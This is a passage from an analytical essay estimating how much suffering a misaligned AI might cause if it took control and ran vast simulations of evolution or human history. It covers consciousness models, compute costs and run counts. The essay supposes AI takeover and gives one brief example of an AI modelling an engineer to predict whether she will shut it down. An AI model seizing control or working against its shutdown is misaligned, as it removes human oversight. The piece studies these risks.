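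*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious. The model combines 13 views of consciousness, from established neuroscientific theories to the rough idea that a thing is conscious if it seems like a person. People judged how likely each system was to have each of 206 indicators, such as representing itself or being made of carbon. Under each view, the model started from a one-in-six chance that the system was conscious and updated that chance using these judgments. It then averaged the results, giving more weight to the views that a small panel of experts found more plausible.

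Humans scored 0.85, chickens 0.49, the language models of 2024 0.08, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 0.006. Shiller and colleagues warn against treating these scores as real probabilities, because they depend heavily on the one-in-six starting point, which was chosen for convenience. The ranking is more robust. Scores for the same animal also varied widely between views, from 0.2 to 0.82 for chickens.

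Nobody ran the model on a simulated chicken. A faithful simulation would presumably still meet the indicators for learning and behaviour, but not the one for being made of carbon. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about how much that difference matters.

More testing may not help much. According to Semafor's *No AI is conscious yet, but future systems may be*, one research team looked for capacities such as thinking about one's own thinking, and concluded that no current AI is conscious but future systems may be. Scott Alexander complained that this replaces the hard question with an easier one. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has since reviewed existing tests and concluded that they can't show whether a machine feels anything, and that he thinks neither side has strong evidence yet.

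Still, most people in these surveys think digital experience is more likely than not, and it seems most likely in a close copy of an animal's brain. There is also less doubt about whether such a copy could suffer. A copied deer brain includes whatever makes deer feel pain, so if the copy is conscious at all, it can probably suffer too.

### How detailed would the simulations be?

An AI might not copy any brains, though. Suppose it wants to know how many rabbits an island will have next year. It could use a standard formula for population growth,

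*N*′ = *N* + *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of rabbits now, *N*′ is the number next year, *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the number the island can feed. With 1,000 rabbits, a growth rate of 0.5 and room for 2,000, the answer is 1,250. That might represent 5,000 births and 4,750 deaths, but the computer has only done one line of arithmetic. There is nothing in it that could have been born or died.

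An *agent model* keeps a record of each rabbit's position, age and energy, and applies rules such as "if energy is low, look for grass". Saad thinks we could already run large, crude social simulations by scaling up strategy games, which handle hundreds of interacting characters. It is hard to believe that a number labelled "energy" is hunger, but there is no obvious point at which adding more rules and memory would turn it into hunger.

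A neuron-level model replaces the rules about grass with a simulation of the cells in the rabbit's brain, and the activity of those cells makes the rabbit look for grass. A molecular model also simulates the proteins and ion channels inside each cell. Each added level of detail takes far more computing power. If functionalism is true, neuron-level detail is probably enough for feeling, and a coarser model might be enough too.

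Tomasik doubts that there is a sharp cut-off for consciousness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he discusses *global workspace theory*, on which many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and conscious experience is the broadcast of the winning process's information to all the rest. But if broadcasting to the whole brain is consciousness, broadcasting to half of it seems to be a bit of consciousness, so Tomasik concludes that consciousness comes in degrees. He is open to the idea that stock exchanges and news networks have some. On his view, an agent model of a rabbit might matter slightly, and a trillion of them together might matter more than slightly. People who find the stock exchange example ridiculous will take it as a reason to reject the theory, or at least to require more than broadcasting for consciousness.

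The AI would choose the coarsest model that answered its question. To predict rabbit numbers, it would use the formula. It is harder to predict whether rabbits' descendants would ever make tools, because that depends on brains that don't exist yet. Someone can watch rabbits and write rules for how they behave, but nobody has watched the animals that might evolve from them over the next fifty million years. This is the best reason to expect brain-level detail in an evolutionary simulation.

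In Tomasik's dialogue, a sceptic asks whether mathematics could replace this trial and error. If you know the possible payoffs and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, you can sometimes calculate the best behaviour directly, so nothing has to learn by suffering. Tomasik answers that it is hard to see how this would work for very specific problems that depend on a lot of data, though he admits he may be failing to imagine it. The calculation also requires knowing the payoffs, and the AI would often be running the simulation because it didn't know them.

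### Could the AI work with probabilities instead?

Yudkowsky objects that an efficient predictor wouldn't simulate particular people at all. You can work out that two dice have a one in six chance of totaling seven by counting the combinations, without rolling them a thousand times. Similarly, an AI predicting whether an engineer will shut it down could start with a 70% chance that she is tired and work out what follows, without running a thousand versions of her, some tired and some alert.

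But working out what the engineer will do may involve modeling a lot of her mind. To get from "tired" to "shuts it down", the model has to represent what she fears, what she remembers about the last false alarm, and how she weighs the two when she wants to go home. Yudkowsky answers his own objection by arguing that a model can leave parts of a mind abstract and still compute the rest in enough detail to be a person. That person wouldn't have to be the engineer or feel the way she feels.

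Dice are easy to model because they have no inner workings that matter. The more the answer depends on how a creature thinks, the less of that thinking the AI can leave out of its model. The objection is therefore a better reason to believe that the AI would avoid simulating people needlessly than to believe that its models would never be people.

### Could it leave most of the animals out?

The AI could also vary the detail within a single simulation. If it is studying the thousand people who build their planet's first superintelligence, it could compute those people's brains and model everyone else only in aggregate, so a world that appears to contain billions of minds might contain a thousand. It could likewise represent a distant forest with a few numbers, and fill in some trees and birds when one of the thousand people walks into it.

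For an AI that wants to know what civilisations value, this seems like the obvious approach, and it would remove nearly all the animals. It works less well if the AI is studying evolution, because then the animals are what it wants to know about. The AI also can't tell in advance which animals will matter, because the fish whose descendants eventually walk on land looks much like the other fish.

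Even so, the AI could often skip the animals that die before they breed, which are the majority, because they don't pass on their genes. If it knows that about 1% of a species' hatchlings survive, and which traits improve their chances, it can pick the survivors at random with the right odds and never simulate the other 99%. It would first have to simulate some hatchlings in detail to learn which traits helped, and repeat this as the species changed. But simulating a few thousand might teach it about as much as simulating billions. These short, painful lives are the main reason to think that evolution is full of suffering, so skipping most of them could reduce the suffering much more than it reduced what the AI learned.

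### How well can a computer predict people without simulating their brains?

There is now some direct evidence about how well people can be predicted without modelling their neurons. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and had the participants complete surveys and experiments. In the latest version of the study, they gave each person's interview and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, and told it to answer further questions as that person would. They did not give it the person's own answers to those questions.

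On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model's answer matched the person's 72.8% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. With only basic facts about the person, such as age, race and politics, the model's answers matched 60.4% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most popular answer.

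The model did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Giving the model a person's interview and survey answers didn't improve its predictions, which were no more accurate than guessing the average choice each time. It overestimated how much people would favor their own earnings.

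Peng, Gui and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to over 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same language model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins and people was only about 0.2, so the twins captured little of what made one person different from another.

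The two studies used different models and asked different kinds of question, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Park and colleagues also checked for some of the problems Peng and colleagues had found. Their simulations based on both interviews and surveys resembled the real person more than a generic one. That suggests at least some of the twins' failures came from the methods or models, not from the lack of a simulated brain.

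These results favour the view that abstract models suffice, at least for opinions. The models didn't simulate anyone's neurons, yet their predictions came fairly close to how consistently people give the same answers when asked again. But predicting a history is harder than predicting a survey answer, which is one choice from a short list. The AI has to get millions of decisions right in sequence, many of them with something at stake, and early errors will affect everything later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that tests of digital twins mostly show how well the twins predict answers researchers already have, not how many real measurements researchers could safely skip. The AI would have the same problem in deciding how many detailed simulations it could replace with abstract ones.

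Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but there is no such record for species that never existed. If the AI had to run some histories in detail to train its predictor, the creatures in them might still suffer, and their number would depend on how quickly the predictor learned.

The predictor itself might also have a mind. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the researchers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street have argued that the characters in people's conversations with language models have minds. If they are right, a twin that answers survey questions may be a small example of what Yudkowsky meant. Language models scored low in Shiller and colleagues' model, which is a reason to doubt this, but the AI's predictors could be very different from the chatbots of 2024.

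### Would the lives be bad?

Suppose the simulated animals do feel. The argument that their lives would be bad starts with how many offspring most animals have. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two young that survive to breed. If a pair of frogs produces 1,000 tadpoles over a lifetime, about 998 of them die before they breed. Many starve or are eaten. If those 998 live for two days each and the two survivors live for two years, the short lives add up to 1,996 days and the long ones to 1,460, so more than half of the total time lived is lived by animals that die within two days.

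But many animals that die young die as eggs or tiny larvae, before they have much of a nervous system, and may feel nothing. Death can also be quick, and being swallowed whole probably hurts for less time than starving. The survivors spend many hours basking, feeding and mating, which may be pleasant. So we can't tell from the number of deaths alone whether these animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure.

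In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of how evolution would shape feelings to argue that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019, he and Zach Groff found an error in the model. In the corrected version, either could outweigh the other.

A simpler model shows why it is so hard to tell. Suppose an animal's motivation depends on the gap between how good success feels, *E*, and how bad failure feels, *S*. Strong feelings use up energy, so evolution keeps the gap the same size while making the feelings as cheap as possible. Let *p* be the chance of failure. If the cost of a feeling rises with the square of its intensity, the cheapest arrangement has

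*pS* = (1 − *p*)*E*.

The left side is the expected suffering and the right side is the expected enjoyment. They are equal even if 99% of animals fail, because evolution makes failure milder when it is more common. If the cost rises with the cube of the intensity instead, the same 99% failure rate gives about ten times as much suffering as enjoyment. With a power of 1.5, there is 99 times as much enjoyment as suffering. Nobody knows which curve is right, or whether evolution adjusts feelings this precisely. There is little selection pressure to soften the pain of an animal that is certain to die.

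So wild lives are plausibly bad on balance, but high mortality alone doesn't prove it. Whether they are bad on balance matters less for whether the simulations would be an s-risk, because the definition counts severe suffering regardless of how much happiness exists alongside it. Even if most mice enjoy their lives, a trillion simulated planets would contain a vast number of mice being eaten alive.

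Human histories would contain more obvious good. Simulated people would fall in love, tell jokes and enjoy their dinners, and many would say they were glad to be alive. They would also have wars, slavery and plagues, and for most of human history, about half of all children died before growing up. An AI that was mainly interested in how reckless species build dangerous technology might choose to simulate the worst periods. If it reran the year before a nuclear war a million times, the simulated people would, on average, live through much worse times than people in our own history did.

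Caviola and Saad asked experts whether digital minds would have good lives overall, and found no consensus, with a slight lean towards yes. The question was about minds that descend from present-day machine learning. The experts' reasons for optimism included that people might design these minds to be happy, and that the minds could rewrite themselves to feel better. An indifferent AI wouldn't design a simulated mouse to be happy, and the mouse couldn't rewrite its own mind.

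### How much does a worm count?

If a simulation resembled Earth, most of the animals in it would be tiny invertebrates such as insects and *nematodes* (microscopic worms that live in soil and water). The total suffering therefore depends on their *moral weight*, meaning how much one invertebrate's suffering counts compared with a typical human's.

The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. The table uses rough figures of 4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's soils and 10^19 insects, with an assumed average of 100,000 neurons per insect. It shows how many humans these animals would be equivalent to under four rules, which are for illustration only.

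| Moral weight of one animal | All nematodes | All insects |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a human | 4 × 10^20 | 10^19 |
| Proportional to neurons | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| Proportional to neurons squared | 5,000 | 14 million |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

If weight is proportional to the number of neurons, insects count for more than a thousand times as much as all of the roughly 8 billion humans, but if it is proportional to the square of that number, they count for less than 1% as much. Both rules are hard to defend, because an African elephant, with about 257 billion neurons, would count for as much as three people under the first and nine under the second.

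Other rules give different answers. Someone might think that a worm's pain, if it has any, fills its whole mind and so is as bad as ours. Or they might think that suffering requires an awareness of oneself as the one in pain, which would exclude nematodes and probably most insects. But even if there is only a 1% chance that nematodes feel anything, and their weight would be proportional to their neurons if they do, their combined expected weight is that of 14 billion people.

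How much the suffering of simulated animals matters may also depend on the speed of the simulation. If the AI runs a history a million times faster than real life, a simulated year takes about 32 seconds. Most people would probably judge the animal's pain by how long it seems to the animal, so a simulated year of pain would count as a full year. But Caviola and Saad's respondents also raised the possibility that welfare depends on how much time passes outside the simulation, in which case that year of pain would matter a million times less.

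The weight we give to worms also matters more in some simulations than in others. A worm has only 302 neurons and is easy to simulate in full, so a careless AI might include every worm. But an AI could also easily replace a worm with a short rule for how much it eats and how fast it breeds. An AI studying the origins of intelligence would need to know how worms affect the soil, and it could probably find that out without simulating any worm brains.

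## How much suffering should be expected?

The expected amount of suffering depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to simulate histories with feeling creatures in them, how many it would run, and how much the creatures in each one would suffer. The number of histories is the least certain of these, since it could be zero or trillions. We can estimate how many histories an AI would have enough computing power to run, starting with the computation that one history takes.

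### What does a human history cost?

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that simulating the mind of everyone who has ever lived would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He assumed 100 billion people living 50 years each, 30 million seconds in a year, and a brain that performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The low figure for the brain comes from scaling up the computation needed to imitate a small piece of the retina. Higher figures come from counting synapses, the connections between neurons, and how often they fire.

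His inputs give a total about fifteen times larger than the one he printed. Multiplying 10^11 people by 50 years and 3 × 10^7 seconds per year gives 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of life, so the total should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. (Bostrom's 2001 draft of the paper gave an even lower range, 10^32 to 10^35.) The error doesn't affect his conclusion. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10^42 operations per second, which would let it simulate all human mental history in at most 15 millionths of a second.

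Bostrom counts only brains because he thinks simulating the rest of the world would add little computation. The simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. If anyone notices a glitch, the simulator can edit their memory or rerun the last few seconds.

These shortcuts suit a simulator that only needs the world to look convincing. An AI that wants to know how often civilisations destroy themselves needs the unobserved parts of the world to behave correctly too, because an unseen mutation can start a plague and weather over an empty ocean can cause a famine. The AI could generate such events at random, but only if it already knew how often they happen.

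Bostrom notes that as a simulated civilisation builds more and faster computers, simulating them might eventually take more computation than simulating the people. Suppose a simulated species trains its first superintelligence with 10^30 operations, and the AI needs a million operations of its own to reproduce each of them. The AI would then need 10^36 operations, only a fifteenth of the high estimate for the brains. The computation would become unmanageable only if the species later built planet-sized computers, which gives the AI another reason to stop the run early.

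### What does evolution cost?

Simulating evolution takes far more computation because so many animals have lived, almost all of them small. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes an estimate that starts from 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. The estimate counts neurons because a simulation can determine which animals are fit only by letting their brains develop, learn and control behaviour.

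The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 *FLOP* (floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers) to simulate one neuron for one second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. Splitting each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units might take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple model.

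The quoted estimate, based on these figures, is that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper bound follows from the figures, but the lower bound is a thousand times too low. At one FLOP per neuron-second, the lowest value listed, simulating 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life would take 10^34 FLOP per second.

An AI interested in animals could skip the earliest part and simulate only the last 500 million years, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 seconds. Keeping 10^25 neurons going for that long takes 1.6 × 10^41 *neuron-seconds*, each of which is one neuron simulated for one second. If each costs 10^7 FLOP, the total is

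1.6 × 10^41 × 10^7 = 1.6 × 10^48 FLOP.

At 10^42 FLOP per second, this would take just under three weeks. A million such histories would take about 50,000 years.

Some of these inputs look too high. Using the published computing requirement for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron lowers the total to about 1.9 × 10^47 FLOP. The rough counts of soil nematodes and insects used earlier imply about 10^24 neurons. Using that figure would lower the total by another factor of ten, but it excludes all marine animals.

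Leaving out bodies makes the estimate of total computation too low. Simulating human brains takes so much computation that Bostrom can reasonably ignore nearly everything else. But a nematode has 302 neurons in a body of about a thousand cells, so simulating its gut and the soil around it might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. The AI would also have to work out what brain each new set of genes produces, because brains change as animals evolve.

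Under the same neuron model, a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each need 1.2 million FLOP per second, for a total of 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Bostrom's range. One evolutionary history then takes as much compute as 12 billion human histories, so an AI that would run a million human histories might not run even one evolutionary history.

### How much computing can a star pay for?

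The figure of 10^42 FLOP per second also needs checking, because computing takes energy. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and used all the Sun's light, it would have about 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

Physics sets a minimum energy for one basic step in computing. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, which destroys the record of which it was. Doing so must release at least

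*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Physicists call this the *Landauer limit*. At 300 K, a warm room, it is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so the Sun's output could pay for at most 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

Real computers use much more energy than the minimum. Today's best AI chips perform roughly a trillion low-precision operations per joule, so each operation uses about 350 million times the Landauer limit. If the AI got this down to a million times the limit, its swarm could do 1.3 × 10^41 FLOP per second. The figure of 10^42 is seven or eight times too high for such a swarm, and even further off if the collectors turn only part of the sunlight into useful power.

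This error almost exactly cancels the one in the estimate of computation per neuron, which was about eight times too high. Correcting both gives about two and a half weeks for one evolutionary history, close to the original answer. The table uses the corrected figures, with the high estimate of 1.5 × 10^37 operations for a human history.

| Kind of history | One history | A million | A trillion |
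|---|---|---|---|
| All human minds | 0.1 milliseconds | 2 minutes | 3.5 years |
| 500 million years of evolution | 2.4 weeks | 45,000 years | 45 billion years |

A superintelligence might build computers that use much less energy than a million times the limit. If they used a thousand times the limit, the swarm would be a thousand times faster. Running the computers at 30 K instead of 300 K would cut the minimum energy by a factor of ten, but the radiators would need 10,000 times the area because cold surfaces give off heat so slowly. *Reversible* computers, which avoid erasing most of their bits, could in principle use less energy than the limit.

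The swarm's speed also fits the 10^25 minds per star that Sotala and Gloor cite. A swarm that did 1.3 × 10^41 operations per second would support 1.3 × 10^25 minds if each needed 10^16 operations per second.

More detail could make evolution impractical to simulate again. If simulating the molecules inside each cell multiplied the original estimate of 1.6 × 10^48 FLOP by a billion, the swarm would need almost 400 million years for a single history, not much less than evolution actually took. A system powered by the light of ten billion Suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, would need about two weeks of computing, though signals would take much longer to cross the galaxy. At neuron level, the same system could run a million evolutionary histories in two and a half minutes of computing.

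An AI that controls one star has enough computing power to simulate almost any number of human histories and a fair number of evolutionary ones. For an AI with many galaxies, computing power is hardly a limit unless the simulations include molecular detail.

### How much experience would one run contain?

At a generous estimate, about 10^22 animals are alive on Earth at any moment. If a simulated planet holds that many for 500 million years (1.6 × 10^16 seconds), each run contains 1.6 × 10^38 *organism-seconds*, where one organism-second is one second in the life of one organism. A million runs contain 1.6 × 10^44.

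The 10^22 figure is the number of animals alive at any one time. If the average animal lives for one day, about 2 × 10^33 animals are born and die in each run. The average lifespan doesn't change the number of organism-seconds, which depends only on how many animals are alive at once and how long the run lasts. But the population may be smaller than 10^22, since the nematodes and insects counted earlier come to about 4 × 10^20, which would give a twenty-fifth as many organism-seconds.

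By definition, one run contains as much animal life as Earth has had in the last 500 million years. If the simulated animals feel what real ones felt, a million runs contain about a million times the suffering in Earth's past. This is true however we weigh a worm's suffering against a deer's, because the same weights apply to simulated and real animals.

Moral weight does matter when comparing evolution with human history. Bostrom's 100 billion people live for 5 × 10^12 years in total. If an animal's experience counts in proportion to its number of neurons, one evolutionary run is worth about 6 × 10^22 human years, or 12 billion human histories. If it counts in proportion to the square of that number, the insects in one run are worth only about 1,400 human histories. Someone who gives small animals no weight would value the run at even less.

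These weights affect whether a given number of simulations would be an s-risk, because the definition compares the outcome with *all* past suffering on Earth, including that of animals. A million human histories would contain a million times as much suffering as people have ever experienced. If weight is proportional to neuron count and people spend about as much of their time in pain as animals do, that would still be less than a ten-thousandth of Earth's past suffering. Matching Earth's total would take 12 billion human histories, and a trillion would contain about 80 times as much.

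### How many runs would be useful?

If an AI simulates histories to learn how often an event happens, the number of histories it needs depends on how rare the event is and how exact the estimate has to be.

Suppose the AI wants to know what fraction *p* of technological species destroy themselves. If it runs *n* independent histories and counts, its typical error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If half of the simulated histories have the outcome whose frequency is being estimated, 100 runs give a standard error of about 5 percentage points and 10,000 runs give half a point. Each extra digit of precision takes a hundred times as many runs, so nearly all the simulated lives are in runs added to get the last few digits.

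Estimating the rate of a rare event takes many more runs. If the event has a small probability *p*, it takes about 100/*p* runs to get within 10% of the true rate. If one planet in a billion produces a technological species, that means simulating 10^11 evolutionary histories. At 2.4 weeks each, one swarm would need about five billion years to run them, which is roughly how long the Sun has left.

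Getting no successes wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. If *n* runs all fail, the AI can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After simulating a million planets with no life or only animals, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 planets in a million produce a technological species. In a galaxy with 10^10 suitable planets, there could still be up to about 30,000 civilisations. The AI would need about 3 × 10^10 failures to be equally confident that there was less than one per galaxy on average. Earth's own history can't rule out such low rates, for the reason given earlier, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

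A clever AI wouldn't run complete histories, though, because it could study the steps separately. It would save each simulated planet that passes one step, restart it many times with different random events, and see how often it passes the next. In the earlier example, life has to pass five steps and each succeeds one time in a hundred, so the chance of passing them all is 10^−10. Measuring that chance to within 10% would take 10^12 complete histories, but only about 50,000 runs of each step, or 250,000 partial histories in total.

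That is four million times fewer runs, and many of them would involve no suffering because there are no animals in the steps where chemistry produces cells and cells become complex. Perhaps 50,000 runs would cover the evolution of animals up to a technological species, and another 50,000 would cover what that species does next. The method works less well if the steps aren't cleanly separate, or if the few planets that pass one step are too alike to represent all the others.

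The AI may also be able to stop simulating long before it has a precise answer. In the earlier example about defences, the heavy ones are worth building only if the chance of strong rivals is above 8%. Suppose the AI simulates 100 regions of space and no strong rivals appear in any of them. If the true chance were 8%, the probability of that result would be only about 1 in 4,000. The AI can therefore build the light defences without knowing whether the chance is 1% or one in a million.

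If the true chance is very close to 8%, the AI would need a huge number of runs to tell whether the chance is above or below that. But then the two options are about equally good, so the AI loses little by guessing.

This seems to show that a few thousand runs would be plenty, but an AI with vast resources loses a lot even from a small mistake. Let *V* be the value of everything it owns and *c* the cost of one run. Suppose its error in estimating some fraction near one half wastes a share of *V* equal to the square of the error. On average, the waste is then 0.25*V*/*n*, and the runs themselves cost *cn*. The total is smallest when

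*n* = 0.5√(*V*/*c*).

For an AI with one star that will last five billion years, this comes to about 170,000 evolutionary histories, or about 19 billion human histories, which take far fewer resources to simulate. For an AI with 10^22 stars, it comes to about 1.7 × 10^16 evolutionary histories, which would use less than a ten-quadrillionth of the AI's resources.

So the number of histories worth running grows more slowly than the AI's resources. With 10^22 times the resources, it is worth running only 10^11 times as many histories. The formula also assumes that the AI can always make use of a slightly better estimate, which isn't true if it has to choose between two kinds of defence, as in the earlier example.

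Errors in the simulation itself also limit how many runs are useful. If the AI's simulated planets are slightly too warm, more runs will reduce the random error in its answer but not the error caused by the extra warmth. Suppose the warmth puts the result off by 0.1 percentage points. After 250,000 runs, the random error is the same size, and further runs are mostly wasted. The AI would do better to improve the model, perhaps by checking it against planets it has visited.

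The AI may also have many questions to answer. With 1,000 types of planet and 10,000 runs of each, it would run ten million histories, though if similar planets gave similar results, it could simulate a few types and estimate the rest. In his report for the Sentience Institute, Saad expects researchers who simulated civilisations or evolution to measure how often things happen would run large numbers of simulations. That seems right, but the number could be in the thousands or the quadrillions, depending on the question and how efficiently the AI samples.

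### A worked example

To see how the pieces fit together, suppose

- there is a 0.1 chance that a misaligned AI gains lasting control,
- if it does, there is a 0.3 chance that it runs detailed human histories,
- if it runs them, there is a 0.3 chance that the people in them are sentient, and
- it runs 10^6 histories.

All four numbers are invented. The expected number of histories with sentient people is then

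0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 10^6 = 9,000.

If the simulated people suffer as much as real ones did, the expected suffering is 9,000 times that in all of human history. That figure is an average over two very different outcomes, since these estimates imply a 99.1% chance of no painful simulated histories and a 0.9% chance of a million.

With one history instead of a million, the expected number is 0.009. With 10^12, it is nine billion. The other inputs matter much less within the range that most people would find reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of misaligned control at 1% would expect 900 histories, and someone who puts it at 50% would expect 45,000. Raising the chance of sentience from 0.3 to 0.9 only triples the answer. Different guesses about the number of runs can therefore change the result by a factor of a trillion, compared with a factor of ten for disagreements about consciousness or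 AI takeover.

The 0.3 chance used for human histories is too high for evolutionary ones. Saad suggests as a rule of thumb that a type of simulation is less likely the more computation it needs, and evolution needs billions of times more than human history. If the chance of running a million evolutionary histories were 0.003 instead of 0.3, the expected number would be 90 instead of 9,000, with 90 times the animal suffering of the last 500 million years. Under the neuron rule for moral weight, that suffering would still far outweigh the suffering in the 9,000 expected human histories.

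### Why unlikely cases dominate

Nobody knows that the AI would run exactly a million histories, so it makes sense to use a range. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an AI that runs human histories runs a million of them and a 1% chance that it runs 10^12. The average is

0.99 × 10^6 + 0.01 × 10^12 ≈ 10^10.

Multiplying by 0.009 gives an expected 90 million histories, ten thousand times more than before. The *median* (the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below) is still a million if the AI runs histories, and zero overall. Almost all of the 90 million comes from a scenario with a probability of 0.009 × 0.01, or about one in 11,000.

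*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) found a similar pattern in a less speculative forecast. Shiller estimated how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence will exist between now and 2050, without assuming that they feel anything. In the median case, most of them are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. But participants in simulations and replacements for office workers contribute most to the expected number, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of them. Shiller suggests that this difference arises because the number of virtual friends tends to depend on how many people want one, while the number of simulated people has no such limit.

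Shiller's forecast is about products that people might buy in the next few decades, so it isn't direct evidence of what a misaligned AI would do with a star. But it shows that the gap between the mean and the median also appears in forecasts about less extreme scenarios than an AI that makes paperclips.

The gap gets worse with a smoother spread of guesses. Suppose the median is a million and the uncertainty follows a bell curve in powers of ten, with a standard deviation of *s* powers of ten. Then

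mean = median × 10^(1.15*s*²).

If *s* is 2, the number has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 10^4 and 10^8, and the mean is 4 × 10^10. If *s* is 3, the corresponding range is 10^3 to 10^9, and the mean is 2.3 × 10^16. The second mean is more than half a million times the first, yet few people could say which range described their uncertainty better.

With *s* at 3, most of the mean comes from numbers of histories around 10^27, to which the curve gives a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. Running that many human histories would take the entire energy output of about 700,000 Suns for five billion years. Someone who chose the bell curve because it looked reasonable near a million probably never asked whether an AI would run so many. They could cut the curve off at the largest number they think any AI would find useful, but their choice of cut-off would then largely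 determine the mean.

The expected value is therefore a poor summary of what is likely to happen, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of the most extreme cases. That is a reason to study how many runs an AI could use. A convincing argument that it would never need more than a million runs would cut the expected suffering in the example with the 1% chance by 99.99%, without changing the typical outcome.

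### What if the inputs affect one another?

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the inputs vary independently, and here they probably don't. For example, suppose misaligned AIs come in two equally common types. Curious ones have a 50% chance of running histories and run two million if they do. Incurious ones have a 10% chance and run only a handful. The average chance is 30% and the average number is a million, as in the worked example. But the curious AIs, which run nearly all the histories, are also the most likely to run any, so the correct expected number is 15,000 rather than the 9,000 found by multiplying averages.

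The link between detail and number could matter more, and it works in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI is equally likely to use very detailed models or crude ones. Detailed models have a 59% chance of being sentient, but they take so much computation that the AI runs only 1,000. Crude models have a 1% chance of being sentient, and the AI runs about two million. The averages are again a 30% chance of sentience and a million histories. The expected number of sentient histories, though, is

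0.1 × 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.59 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 2,000,000) ≈ 310.

That is about 29 times lower than 9,000, even though every average is the same. The argument is weakest here, because its largest numbers tend to come from the simulations that need the least compute, while its best reasons for expecting sentience apply to those that need the most. Combining the number of runs from a crude model with the chance of sentience from a brain copy gives an estimate for a simulation that no one would run.

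If the AI uses the same kind of model in every history, a 30% chance that this kind of model is sentient means a 30% chance that all the histories contain feeling people and a 70% chance that none do. Running a million more histories would add to the suffering if the model is sentient, but it wouldn't make it more likely that any of them contains suffering.

### What probabilities have people published?

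Saad's 2023 report has the most relevant figures, although they are for a somewhat different question. He considers simulations that model at least tens of thousands of minds and their interactions. Barring a catastrophe or strict regulation, he thinks there is a more than 90% chance that people will run at least thousands of these simulations within a century for research, entertainment or business. They could be much cruder than an ancestor simulation.

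For simulations with conscious minds, he starts from the 60% chance that they become feasible. If they do, Saad gives these chances that somebody runs them on a large scale, by which he means at least thousands of simulations:

| Outcome, if conscious simulations are feasible | Probability |
|---|---|
| People run them without believing they are conscious | about 40% |
| Somebody runs them intentionally | about 60% |
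| Nobody runs them on a large scale | about 25% |

The figures add up to 125% because the first two outcomes can both happen. A 75% chance of at least one of them implies a 25% chance of both. Multiplying the 75% by the 60% chance of feasibility gives a 45% chance that somebody runs conscious simulations on a large scale, provided technological progress continues.

That 45% includes simulations that people run for their own purposes, so it isn't an estimate for misaligned AI. A thousand small simulated towns would be enough to count. The estimate also leaves open whether the simulated minds would suffer.

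The 25% chance that nobody runs them includes about 5% for a universal human ban, the 15% mentioned earlier for takeovers by AIs that choose not to run them, and presumably the rest for other reasons. Because the 15% covers only those takeovers, Saad's total probability of AI takeover, given that conscious simulations are feasible, must be at least 15% and could be much higher.

To work out how likely an AI is to run the simulations after a takeover, we need to know how likely he thinks a takeover is. If *t* is the chance of takeover, the chance that the AI then refrains from running them is 0.15/*t*. That is 75% if *t* is 20%, 50% if *t* is 30%, and 25% if *t* is 60%. The 0.3 chance of running histories in the worked example corresponds to a *t* of about 21%.

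Since Saad expects superintelligent systems to run large simulations by default, he may think that more than half of the AIs that took control would do so. His figures would then imply a chance of takeover above 30%, more than three times the 0.1 used in the example. But his threshold for a large scale is "thousands of simulations", so his probabilities don't distinguish between an AI that runs 5,000 and one that runs 10^12.

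## Would human control or other measures reduce the suffering?

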